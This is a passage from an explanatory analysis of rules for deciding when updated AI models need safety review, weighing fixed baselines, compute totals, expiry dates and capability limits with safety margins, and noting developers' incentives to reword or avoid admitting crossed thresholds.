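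A fixed baseline flags every release from update 2 onwards, but it soon stops distinguishing major releases from minor ones. Once a model is more than 5 points above the original, every later version needs a full review, even one that only corrects spelling mistakes. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline more narrowly. Its threshold for new kinds of biological weapons compares what a well-funded team could do with the model to what the same team could do with the best AI models of 2023. This keeps the threshold's meaning stable without requiring a review of every release.

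Adding up compute takes little work, and an inspector can check the total from the developer's records. But the rule worked in this series partly by luck. If each update had used 3% of the original compute instead of 10%, the total would have been 18% and the rule would never have been triggered, even though the scores would have been the same.

An expiry date works even if nobody notices a change, so it also covers new tools and wider use. But the timing is arbitrary. In the series, a six-monthly review happens to fall two weeks after update 5, but it could as easily have fallen five months after. Shorter intervals can lead to rushed tests, as Anthropic found with three-monthly deadlines. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety policies, quotes one policy that combines the two approaches by aiming for quarterly tests, or earlier ones if performance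 has risen sixfold. A sixfold rise is so large that the quarterly schedule would probably trigger most of the tests.

A limit set in advance is the only rule in the table that directly addresses whether the model is too dangerous. It works badly without a safety margin, because a model with a true score of exactly 60 has a 50% chance of a measured score below 60. With a warning line at 55, the chance of catching update 5 rises to 95%. The drawback is a 63% chance of reviewing update 4 and a 16% chance of reviewing update 3. A line at 55 is almost the same as requiring the developer to prove, at the 5% level, that the score is below 60.

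Limits also give developers a reason not to admit that a model has reached them. GovAI reports that this was one justification for Anthropic rewriting its policy, since crossing the old thresholds would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Developers do not always act on this incentive, as OpenAI did declare that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. But Constantin reports that OpenAI had begun rewriting its framework after the model came close to that threshold.

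A developer can also reword a limit. *Silent Revision* records a threshold for AI research that originally covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. The later version covers only one that "has been used" this way, so the limit no longer applies before the acceleration has happened. A limit in law would be harder to change, which would also make a badly chosen one harder to correct.

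Measurement error causes needless reviews under any rule based on comparison. Suppose a developer re-releases a model with no real change, and the rule requires a review whenever the measured rise exceeds 5 points. Random error alone would trigger a review about 12% of the time. Averaging four tests of each model would cut that to about 1%, which is probably cheaper than the extra reviews.

The combined rule in the last row of the table requires four full reviews in 60 weeks, compared with six if every update needed approval. A six-month expiry date would not add any reviews, because the longest gap between them is 20 weeks. It would matter if the developer stopped releasing new models but kept adding tools and customers to an old one.
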